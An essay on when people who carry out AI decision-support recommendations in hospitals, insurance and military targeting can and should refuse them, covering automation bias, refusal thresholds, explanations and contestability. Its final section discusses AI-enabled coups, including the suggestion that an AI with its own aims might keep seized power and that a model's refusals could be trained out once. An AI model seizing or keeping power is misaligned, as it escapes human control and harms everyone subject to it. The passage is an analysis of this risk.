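# Giving the people who carry out AI recommendations enough reasons to refuse harmful ones

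## Who carries out AI recommendations, and what refusing one involves

Many AI systems produce a score, a warning or a proposed action, and a person decides what to do with it. These are called decision-support systems, and hospitals, insurers, welfare agencies, courts and armed forces use them. A common argument for keeping a person in the process is that they can stop a harmful recommendation before it does damage. The implementer is the person who carries out, approves or passes on the recommended action. Implementers override a recommendation when they act differently from it, and refuse it when they decline to carry out the recommended action, whether or not they take a different one instead.

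Three invented cases show the position of people who carry out AI recommendations. In the first, an emergency department nurse finds a sepsis alert in a patient's chart. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and the alert recommends calling the physician at once. The patient came in with an asthma attack, and the nurse knows that the drug he inhaled half an hour ago raises the heart rate, one of the readings that triggered the alert.

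A claims reviewer at a health insurer has forty files to close by the end of the day. In one file, the software recommends ending payment for a patient's stay in a rehabilitation clinic because patients with her diagnosis usually go home after sixteen days. A physiotherapist noted yesterday that she cannot yet climb the stairs to her flat.

An officer at a headquarters has a few minutes to approve or reject a building that an AI system has proposed as a target and given a high score. The newest image in the file is four days old, and nothing on the screen shows who has entered the building since.

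In all three cases, following the software's recommendation could do serious harm, and so could refusing it. The man with asthma may also have sepsis, the rehabilitation patient may be fit to leave, and the building may hold a rocket crew about to fire.

The nurse's situation closely resembles a real one. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that two emergency departments in San Diego connected to their patients' charts. The hospitals sent its alerts to nurses, who open charts more often than physicians do, and left each nurse to decide whether a physician needed to know. Nurses saw fewer than two alerts a month on average. They answered a little over half by saying they would notify the physician immediately, and closed about 6% without any answer. Among sepsis patients, 9.5% died in hospital,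 compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. This was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, and it gives only some idea of the benefit of correct alerts. The researchers did not examine the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so the harm from false alerts is unknown.

### The other parties

The developer builds the system and decides what appears on the screen. The adopter is the hospital manager, insurance executive or commander who brings the system in and decides how much time and how many colleagues the implementer has. The affected person is the patient, the claimant or someone inside a targeted building, and may never learn that software took part. A system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs and get a reasoned answer or a correction. Contestability matters to affected persons as well as to implementers.

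The EU's AI Act draws similar lines. *Article 14* distinguishes the "provider" of a high-risk system from the "deployer" and from the individuals whom the deployer assigns to oversee it. Those individuals must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the act places responsibility mainly on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of excessive reliance. An implementer can have the legal power to refuse but lack the time or information to use it, and other people are responsible for providing both.

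One person can also hold two of these jobs at once. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. The claims reviewer with forty files is in a similar position.

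### Four possible outcomes

A recommendation is either sound or wrong, and the implementer either follows it or overrides it. A recommendation can be wrong even if its facts are accurate. For example, the software may correctly identify a command post but propose a strike that is unlawful because the building is full of civilians.

| | Implementer follows | Implementer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is sound | correct following | mistaken override |
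| Recommendation is wrong | overreliance | correct override |

Appropriate reliance means landing in the top left and bottom right cells: following sound recommendations and overriding wrong ones.

How often implementers override recommendations doesn't show how well they judge them, although a rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping and a high one looks like healthy independence or stubbornness. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works through the arithmetic for decisions with two options, where overriding a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right answer. Suppose the system is right in seven cases out of ten and the implementer overrides three of the ten recommendations, a rate of 30%. If those three are the wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If all three are sound, the implementer has also followed the three wrong ones, and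 only four decisions in ten are correct.

An implementer who cannot tell sound from wrong recommendations lands in between. Write p for the share of recommendations that are sound and a for the share the implementer follows. Expected accuracy is then

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p),

which comes to 58% when both shares are 70%. Following every recommendation blindly would have given 70%. For someone without the ability to discriminate, each additional override makes matters worse on average, as long as the system is right more often than not.

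Overriding too many recommendations also lowers accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a system is right a proportion p of the time, an implementer who follows less than 2p − 1 of its recommendations is always less accurate than the system alone. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 80%. Anyone who overrides more than one recommendation in five lowers accuracy, however well they choose, because only one in ten is wrong and more than half of their overrides therefore reject correct recommendations.

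Final accuracy can also mislead. With the same 70% system, one group of implementers might follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them sound. This group stops every wrong recommendation but also overrides many sound ones. Another group might follow 90% and override only sound recommendations, so that every wrong one is carried out. Both groups end at 60% accuracy. If the wrong recommendations are air strikes on the wrong house, the first group prevents all of those strikes and the second carries them all out. Only a count of all four outcomes shows this difference.

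In hospitals, similar override rates can reflect mostly good decisions or mostly bad ones. Prescribing software warns physicians about allergies, interactions and doses, and a physician overrides the warning by ordering the drug anyway. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which physicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of such warnings. In one, by Nanji and colleagues, physicians overrode 77.4% of allergy warnings and 78.0% of warnings about kidney function. Clinical reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

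Researchers have had the same problem in experiments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found studies that reported how often people agreed with an AI, or how often they switched to its answer after first giving their own. Neither number shows whether the AI was right. A person may also agree with the AI simply because they had already reached the same answer.

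### Four steps of a refusal

To refuse a harmful recommendation, an implementer has to notice a problem, judge it serious enough to act on, be able and willing to stop, and get the objection to someone who acts on it. A refusal can fail at any of these steps, and fixing one may not help with the others.

This division draws heavily on Sterz and colleagues, who ask when a person overseeing an AI system can reduce risk. They name four conditions: causal power (an available action that makes a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Their account treats oversight as something one person does. Considering what happens once an objection reaches a colleague or superior means including the organisation around that person.

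To notice that a recommendation is harmful, a person needs something to compare it with. The nurse has the inhaler and the reviewer has the physiotherapist's note, but the officer has little beyond what the system supplies. A developer can help by providing an explanation, which is useful here to the extent that it lets a person check the recommendation with less work than redoing the task (its verifiability). A stated confidence level can also help if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. The recommendation itself can also make a problem harder to notice. Sterz and colleagues point out that a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to attend to the facts that fit it.

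A person who doubts a recommendation still has to judge whether the doubt is serious enough to justify refusing. The nurse may think the alert is probably false and still call the physician, because the call takes only a few minutes and a missed case of sepsis can be fatal. How strong the doubt must be depends on how much harm would come from wrongly refusing and from wrongly complying, which the theory of justified refusal makes precise.

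Some people have options to stop an AI recommendation that they cannot use in practice. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a chance to give input that the workplace disregards by default. An option to override can also be unusable if it lasts only an instant. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

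People who have the power to refuse a recommendation may still be unwilling to use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an implementer who must file a report after every override may let a bad recommendation pass because they can't give a good written explanation for refusing it. A small experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, offers some support. Radiologists were given chest X-rays with results from a supposed AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the radiologists ordered needless follow-up in 86.0% of cases if they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and in 80.5% if they believed it would delete it. The gap is modest and comes from five radiologists and eight images, but its direction is what one would expect if people did not want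 a recorded disagreement with a machine.

The last step, escalation, means passing a doubt to someone with the authority to stop or change the action. It is easy to overlook because the implementer may feel that the matter ended with the refusal. If the officer rejects the target but the next officer on shift approves it, the refusal has changed nothing for the people in the building. If the reviewer pays one claim and tells nobody, the same rule keeps producing the same proposal for other patients. Escalation also requires that someone with the necessary authority exists and answers in time. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of sepsis systems, finds that the literature is inconsistent even about who should receive an alert and what should trigger escalation.

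Making it easier for people to stop, or to be heard, will tend to increase overrides of every kind. Whether the additional overrides are correct depends on how well people notice and judge problems.

### Automation bias

The best-known obstacle to noticing that a recommendation is harmful is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

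Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both forms in one experiment, using an alert system that predates current AI tools. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each list of drugs contained one dangerous error. In some scenarios the software gave correct alerts, in others it gave none, and in the rest it missed the real error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the drug reference built into the program.

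Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous error in 49.1% of scenarios. When the software failed to flag the error, they missed it in 77.8%. False alarms led them to withhold a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without alerts. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a difference. With correct alerts, the students missed the error in 8.3% of scenarios, so a student who had learned to ignore the software would have harmed more patients than one who trusted it when it worked.

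Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

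Errors of omission may be harder to deal with. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance and stop looking. They then have no recommendation to refuse, and there is no point at which to give them a warning or ask a second question. Afterwards, the file shows that the clinician missed something but contains no trace of the software. The paper is conceptual and the idea is untested, but the students' result with silent software fits it.

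A good track record can make the problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, cites this review and adds that officers face pressure to decide quickly and often lack the training to understand how AI goes wrong.

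According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. People sometimes distrust automated advice more than it deserves, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. The odds that they overturned a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, but they also dismissed thirteen correct findings by the AI.

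### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what a refusal requires and what follows from given error rates, as the arithmetic above does. It cannot supply the rates.

In experiments, the researcher knows which recommendations were wrong, and so can count how often people accept and refuse both right and wrong ones. But experimental conditions often differ from those of the real job. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. Even with real radiologists, Bernstein and colleagues could not reproduce the legal and financial consequences of a mistake. Experimenters also tend to include far more wrong recommendations than a working system would produce, so their figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often people err at work.

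Field records show what implementers did in their own jobs, where their decisions had real consequences, but usually not whether those decisions were right. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians had to go back through patients' charts to judge an override, and only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from the drugs. Records of alerts also omit problems for which no alert appeared.

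A case report can follow a single decision through all four steps, including how a superior responded to the objection, which experiments and click logs normally don't capture. It can't show how often such decisions occur, and because cases come to light mostly when something went wrong, a refusal that prevented harm is unlikely to be reported. Surveys can cover some of what the other sources miss, such as whether staff know where to take a doubt and what they fear will happen if they do. But people may not act under a heavy workload the way they predict in a questionnaire.

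## Theory: when a refusal is justified and what makes it possible

A simple rule shows how much doubt is enough to justify a refusal. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is harmful (in the accuracy formula above, p meant the share of sound ones). Let H be the cost of carrying out a harmful recommendation and B the cost of refusing a sound one. Following the recommendation has an expected cost of pH, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Refusing is the better choice when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

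p > B / (B + H).

When both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. When following a harmful recommendation does 99 times as much damage as an unnecessary refusal, the threshold is 1%, so the implementer should refuse even a recommendation that is 98% likely to be sound. For the nurse with the sepsis alert, wrongly refusing is the worse mistake. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless call to the physician, she should call unless she is more than 99% sure that the alert is false.

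### A worked example

Suppose the claims reviewer's software recommends ending payment in 1,000 files, and that in 20 of them the patient cannot yet manage at home. The program also puts a warning flag on files in which a therapist's recent note conflicts with the recommendation. The flag appears on 16 of the 20 harmful recommendations and on 49 of the 980 sound ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

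Before the reviewer opens a file, p is 2%. Sixteen of the 65 flagged recommendations are harmful, so a flag raises p to about 25%. Four of the 935 unflagged ones are harmful, so without a flag p falls to about 0.4%. If sending a patient home too early is nine times as bad as paying for a few unnecessary days, H equals 9B and the threshold is 10%, so the reviewer should refuse the flagged recommendations and follow the others.

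Of her 65 refusals, 49 will then be mistaken overrides. A manager who looked only at those 65 files might conclude that she is too suspicious. But if she followed all the recommendations, 16 more patients would go home too early, and the total cost would be more than twice as high.

Now suppose the insurer penalises reviewers for every refusal, right or wrong, and that the penalty weighs as much with her as a cost of 5B. Write S for this sanction. Even if she cares about harm to patients as much as the rule requires, she will now refuse only when

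p > (B + S) / (B + H),

which is 60%. At 25% she complies. The flag is as accurate as before, but it no longer protects anyone. Penalising only the refusals that turn out to be mistaken would bring her threshold down to 40%, which is still too high. The insurer could keep the penalty for every refusal and also punish reviewers who carry out harmful recommendations, but it would take a punishment of 50B to bring the threshold back to 10%.

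Asking someone who can find out the truth may be better than either complying or refusing. Suppose a call to the clinic's physician always settles the question, at a loss of 0.5B. For a flagged file, the expected loss is about 2.2B from complying, about 0.75B from refusing, and 0.5B from calling. Calling about all 1,000 files would bring a total loss of 500B, so a call makes sense only where there is already some reason for doubt. With these numbers, calling is the best choice when p is between about 6% and 50%.

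| What the reviewer does | Harmful recommendations carried out | Sound recommendations refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 180B |
| Refuses all 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 980B |
| Refuses the 65 flagged ones | 4 | 49 | 85B |
| Calls the physician about the 65 flagged ones | 4 | 0 | 68.5B |

Calling the physician is better than refusing all 65 recommendations only if he wrongly approves no more than one of the 16 harmful ones. If he wrongly approves two, calling is slightly worse.

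The flag is useful because it appears 16 times as often on harmful recommendations as on sound ones (80% against 5%). With a threshold of 10% and a starting probability of 2%, a sign of trouble justifies a refusal only if it is more than about 5.4 times as common among harmful recommendations as among sound ones. An explanation that is equally convincing for harmful and sound recommendations doesn't help. If the reviewer finds the software's reasons convincing in 90% of the sound files and 90% of the harmful ones, then 18 of the 900 convincing files are harmful, and p is still 2%, even though she may feel more certain.

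The rule does not specify whose interests count. An insurer that gave harm to patients a ninth of its proper weight would treat H as equal to B, set the threshold at 50%, and tell its reviewers to ignore the flag. Some refusals also do not depend on weighing interests. Soldiers, for example, have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

The rule helps only if the implementer's doubts separate harmful recommendations from sound ones well enough. Suppose the software shows no flag and the reviewer relies on her own impressions. She doubts 16 of the 20 harmful recommendations, but also 294 of the 980 sound ones. Only about 5% of the recommendations she doubts are harmful, which is below the threshold. If she refuses every recommendation she doubts, the total cost is 330B, nearly twice the cost of following them all.

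This argument gets stronger as systems get more accurate. If one recommendation in 100,000 is harmful and H is still 9B, a doubt justifies a refusal only if it is about 11,000 times as likely to arise for a harmful recommendation as for a sound one, and few people's doubts are that precise.

Philosophers have discussed the same choice for human authorities. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the problem as whether "subjecting one's will to that of another" can be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), his answer is that a person normally has authority over others if they would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. The directives should rest on the same reasons. For example, a taxpayer already has reason to contribute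 a fair share, and the tax code saves her from having to work out how much that is.

For Raz, such a directive is a pre-emptive reason. It gives the person a reason to act as directed and a reason not to act on the considerations it was meant to settle. If she weighed those considerations again in addition to the directive, she would bring back the errors that following the authority was supposed to avoid.

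Raz limits pre-emption in several ways. A directive replaces only the reasons within its scope. A manager's instruction may replace an employee's view about which task is more efficient, but not the employee's objection that a task is dangerous or immoral. People can also override a directive when it is clearly wrong, as long as they do not reconsider the question every time. In some matters, such as choosing friends, deciding for oneself may matter more than deciding well.

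People who defer may still object. *Reason and Authority in Administrative Law* (Grant, 2017) cites Raz's remark that pre-emption does not stop people from criticising an authority for ignoring certain reasons. Pre-emption only stops them from acting on some of those reasons. Even under a strict duty to follow the software, then, the claims reviewer could end the payment and report that the software had missed the physiotherapist's note. The report would do little for this patient, but it might help later ones.

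*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers what Lange calls AI preemptionism, the view that a reliable AI system's output replaces the user's own reasons for a belief. The main argument for this view is that if the system has a better track record than the user, any compromise between their judgments risks lowering accuracy.

Lange rejects this view for three reasons. A system with an excellent record can look infallible, so users assume it has already taken into account whatever they know. Users can find it hard to tell when a system has become unreliable, because it shows no hesitation and gives no reasoning that might strike them as incoherent. And a physician who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output loses her understanding of the case and gains nothing. The second and third objections are weaker against systems that give detailed reasons and state their uncertainty,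 although those reasons can also mislead.

Lange proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The inhaler in the asthma case may be a reason of the last kind, because the software may have no record of the drug that raised the patient's heart rate. The nurse would add little by pointing to the raised heart rate itself, which the alert already reflects.

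He does not say in his proposal how strong any of these grounds must be. An overconfident person can find "independent reasons" in almost every file, as the reviewer with 294 unfounded doubts did. Counting how often each kind of doubt is correct would show which kinds justify a refusal, but implementers rarely have such counts.

It is also hard to say in advance when deference should stop. Raz exempts experts from authority in their own fields, so a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that people without expertise can also recognise an authority's mistakes, because they know something about the particular case. He imagines a government that reasonably bans travel between districts during a pandemic. A citizen at the edge of one district has a sick relative who lives a few streets away in the next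 and cannot get proper care. She knows nothing special about epidemics, but she has good reason to think the rule is wrong for her.

No list of subjects would let her decide beforehand when to stop deferring. She has to consider whether this case is an exception, which is the kind of thinking pre-emption was meant to spare her. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani also criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Implementers face a similar difficulty when they know only the system's average accuracy, which does not show how well it does on cases like the one in front of them.

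Quigley suggests replacing pre-emption with a habit of obedience that certain warning signs interrupt. The flag in the worked example could be such a sign. The reviewer would follow 935 recommendations without further thought and use her time on the other 65.

Being very accurate does not give a system the right to give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. It also describes Stephen Darwall's objection to Raz, which uses the example of a client who might do better by always following her financial adviser's instructions but does not owe the adviser obedience. Raz can reply that the adviser only makes recommendations for people who want financial gain.

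The same distinction applies to a hospital's software. A nurse who must act on its alerts must do so because the hospital told her to, and the hospital has to justify that instruction. It may have good reasons besides the software's accuracy. Raz, for example, regards coordination as a major source of legitimate authority, and an ambulance crew that ignores the dispatch software may leave another district without cover. Such effects are part of B, and they raise the threshold for refusing.

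### Explanations that let people check

Even an accurate system makes a few mistakes, and someone has to find them. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. In terms of the worked example, a good explanation lowers the cost of a review.

Fok and Weld's main illustration is a maze. An AI reports whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Solving the maze may require a long search through dead ends, while checking a path takes only as many steps as the path has. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is fast.

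An explanation may let a user confirm an answer but not rule it out. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid path does not prove that it has none. Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, drawing the path to that exit is not enough, because the user still has to find the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. The equivalent for the claims reviewer would be seeing the evidence for keeping the patient in the clinic next to the evidence for sending her home.

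The most common explanations list or highlight the features that influenced the output most, such as a defendant's age or certain words in a film review. They tell the user something about how the system reached its answer but, unlike the path through the maze, usually do not show whether the answer is right. Highlighted text can allow a check in some tasks. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted biography settles where Albert Einstein was born. But a few highlighted words of praise do not establish that a film review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film.

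Seeing a flaw in the system's reasoning can help, but Fok and Weld give two reasons why it often doesn't. A system can reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons, and then the explanation won't reveal the error. It can also reach a right answer for bad reasons, and a user who rejects those reasons may then reject a sound recommendation. Suppose a system that looks for lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung. A physician should trust the result less, but the patient may still have cancer, so the physician has to examine the scan herself.

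An explanation can also be useful without describing how the system reached its answer. A person can use the drawn path to check the answer even if the AI found it in some other way. But a faithful description of a model's internal weights may be far too long for anyone to check. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations are useful to developers and auditors, but their argument concerns only people deciding individual cases.

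They support the argument with published experiments on 29 tasks. The person and the AI together clearly made better decisions than either alone only on the five tasks where the explanations allowed checking. But they classified the explanations after the results were known, so this is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance would give.

Some recommendations cannot be verified when they are made, however good the explanation. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. The implementer can check only the facts behind the prediction and whether the system has been right about similar people. The officer is in a similar position. He can see that the newest image is four days old, which does not tell him who is in the building now but does give him a reason to ask for a new image.

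Judging implementers by results alone would be unfair in such cases. Fok and Weld point out that of two borrowers with identical loan applications, one may repay and the other default. If relying on the AI counts as appropriate only when the AI turns out to be right, it was appropriate for one application and not the other, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what was known. When one mistake is much worse than the other, how bad each mistake is also has to count. The software is right about 75% of the flagged files, so if the claims reviewer considered only accuracy, she would follow it. Because sending a patient home too early is nine times as bad as paying for a few unnecessary days, she is still right to refuse all 65 flagged recommendations, including the 49 that turn out to be sound.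 Counting the actual results is still necessary, because nobody can work out the probabilities without them.

A person who recognises that a recommendation is wrong may still not know what to do instead. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the right label for an image only 10% of the time but lets users see at once when it is wrong. A user who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with this system, and one who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. Both reject every wrong answer, but the weaker user makes far more mistakes when choosing a different label. An implementer who refuses a harmful recommendation may likewise need help choosing another action.

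The implementer may also have to convince a superior. Fok and Weld draw on research on group problem-solving, in which a member with the right answer can win over the others if the group shares a way of reasoning and has enough information, the others can recognise a correct solution, and the member has enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A physiotherapist's note that a supervisor can open in seconds helps meet these conditions far more than a feeling that something is wrong.

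### The power and the will to refuse

A person may be able to check a recommendation and still have no influence on what happens. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from autonomous weapons and proposes two conditions for human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

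Tracking can be tested in a decision-support system by changing a fact that should matter and checking whether the final action changes. If families move into the building the officer is reviewing as a target, the test is whether the strike still goes ahead. The software may have no way to take the families into account, but the software and officer together can still pass if he learns about them, rejects the target, and is not overruled. If he approves targets without new information, his signature makes the strike traceable to him, but the decision doesn't depend on who is inside.

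The condition does not settle whose reasons should prevail when people disagree. If an insurer wants shorter stays while the reviewer wants the patient to recover, she may have to resist software that follows the insurer's reasons perfectly.

Sterz and colleagues focus on the person in the process. They propose that someone is effective at oversight if and only if they meet all four conditions introduced earlier (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions). Each is a matter of degree, and how much a person needs depends on the situation. A stop button may give enough causal power over a factory robot, while someone checking university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem.

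They hold that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how they deal with a risk. To be an effective overseer, the person must also want to do the job properly. A racist official who deliberately overturns good recommendations for Black applicants is fully responsible for the result, but is a bad overseer. A reviewer who gets one minute per file and cannot open the clinical notes lacks epistemic access, so on this account the insurer cannot make her morally responsible for harmful denials just by having her sign them.

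The worked example shows how a lack of causal power affects someone with the right intentions. Suppose a refusal stands only with probability s, because supervisors reverse the rest, but the reviewer pays the sanction S every time. She will then refuse only when

p > (B + S/s) / (B + H).

With a mild sanction equal to B, her threshold is 20% if every refusal stands, and she refuses the flagged recommendations. If supervisors reverse half of her refusals, the threshold rises to 30%, and she complies. It rises because she faces the same sanction from the insurer for a refusal that is now half as likely to stand.

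Measures that help with one condition can damage another. Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay closer attention when they must justify their decisions, but accountability can also discourage refusals, as with the override reports described earlier. People in badly designed jobs may also override recommendations just to feel needed. Sterz and colleagues suggest training people with examples of the system's errors, letting them form their own view before they see the output, and selecting the outputs that most need review. A related study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), adds that satisfying, meaningful work makes good intentions more likely, although designers may not be able to stop people who have conflicting interests.

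The four conditions describe a person's situation, so a hospital could meet all of them and still not know whether its patients are safer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The definition includes the risks that human intervention creates, so a mistaken override counts against the overseer. To show that its oversight is effective in this sense, a hospital would have to compare harms with and without it, not just list its stop buttons and training courses.

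### From explaining a decision to contesting it

If the claims reviewer notices the error and refuses, she still needs a way to get the software corrected. Research on contestability deals with this problem. Much of it began with the people a system makes decisions about. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives them a right to contest certain fully automated decisions.

In *Designing Contestability*, Hirsch and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to their work on a tool that scores how well psychotherapists conduct their sessions. The therapists used the tool themselves, but its scores could also affect their careers. The researchers proposed that such a tool let therapists trace a score back to what was said in the session and challenge it if it was wrong.

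*Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) extends contestability to professionals who use software to make decisions about others, such as lawyers who use it to select the documents relevant to a lawsuit. An explanation leaves the lawyer a passive recipient. The paper argues that professionals should be able to question the software and help shape how it works, so that they keep using their own judgement and remain responsible for the result. This is close to the implementer's problem, because the person who objects is now the one who has to carry out the recommendation.

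The implementer also needs a standard to appeal to. In their work on contesting algorithmic decisions, Henin and Le Métayer distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system produced its output, from a justification, which gives reasons why the output is good. A justification needs a norm from outside the system, such as a law or a medical guideline. "Patients with this diagnosis usually go home after sixteen days" may explain the recommendation to end payment. To justify it, the insurer would have to show that this patient meets the conditions for a safe discharge. Even if the explanation is accurate, the reviewer can contest the justification by pointing to the stairs, and she could be right to refuse.

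*Contestable AI by Design*, by Alfrink and colleagues, lists features that make it possible to challenge AI decisions, including safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let affected people and outsiders examine the system. Besides a button to reject a recommendation, the reviewer would need a way to state her reason, reach someone who can reopen the decision, and have the insurer look for similar errors in other files.

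*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that contestable systems must be able to exchange reasons with people or other machines and revise how they make decisions when an objection succeeds. Computational argumentation represents claims as a network in which some support a conclusion and others attack it. In the reviewer's file, the average length of stay would support ending payment, and the note about the stairs would attack that conclusion. If she added the note, the program could recalculate how strongly the conclusion was supported and show what had changed.

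This would make a disagreement easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide how much each argument counts. If the insurer gives the average length of stay a very high weight, the note will never change the result. And if a system revised itself after every objection, mistaken or dishonest objections could make it worse. Contestability therefore requires a way to reject objections as well as accept them, and a person independent enough to decide which to do.

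There is little evidence that any of this prevents harm. These works offer arguments, design proposals, literature reviews and prototypes. None of them measures whether professionals using a contestable system refuse harmful recommendations more often without also refusing sound ones more often. One way to test this would be to give reviewers the same files with and without a way to challenge the software, and count how many harmful and sound recommendations they accept and refuse in each case.

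### Refusal as a limit on power

An implementer's refusal can also restrain a ruler who wants to arrest opponents or ignore an election, because the ruler needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled Coups*, argue that even dictators depend on others, and that advanced AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of people who might refuse. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to use such systems for a coup, and that this could happen even in established democracies.

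The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that a refusal will stop it. Suppose a plan needs n people, each of whom refuses independently with probability r, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that it goes ahead is (1 − r)ⁿ. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, a plan that needs ten people goes ahead about 60% of the time, and one that needs a hundred goes ahead about 0.6% of the time. Real plans can go ahead despite some refusals, and people watch what their colleagues do before they decide, so the actual effect could be much smaller. Still, if a leader can do with ten people what used to take a hundred, there are fewer people who might refuse.

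Software that only recommends actions leaves people in their jobs, but it may still weaken this restraint. An official who receives a list of names with risk scores may not realise that everyone on it belongs to the opposition. She can refuse to help target the opposition only if she knows that is what the list is for.

One objection to relying on refusal is that large numbers of officials and soldiers have cooperated with terrible abuses, so refusal may never have been as strong a restraint as its defenders suppose. Another is that it can stop legitimate action, since officials can refuse to carry out an elected government's lawful decisions just as they can refuse to help with a coup. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar worry in political philosophy, that a few capricious people could block morally urgent goals by withholding their consent. A society that depends on refusal has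 to accept some mistaken refusals, just as the claims reviewer does.

A leader who replaces people with AI also becomes dependent on it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues on the forum LessWrong that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to control it while it did so. If the AI had aims of its own, it might keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but it would not protect everyone else from a reckless one.

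Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would replace some of the restraint that human staff now provide. That protection would depend on whoever controls the training. A general with a thousand reluctant officers has to find a thousand replacements, while someone who controls a model may need to change it only once to remove the refusal from every copy.

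## Experiments on explanations

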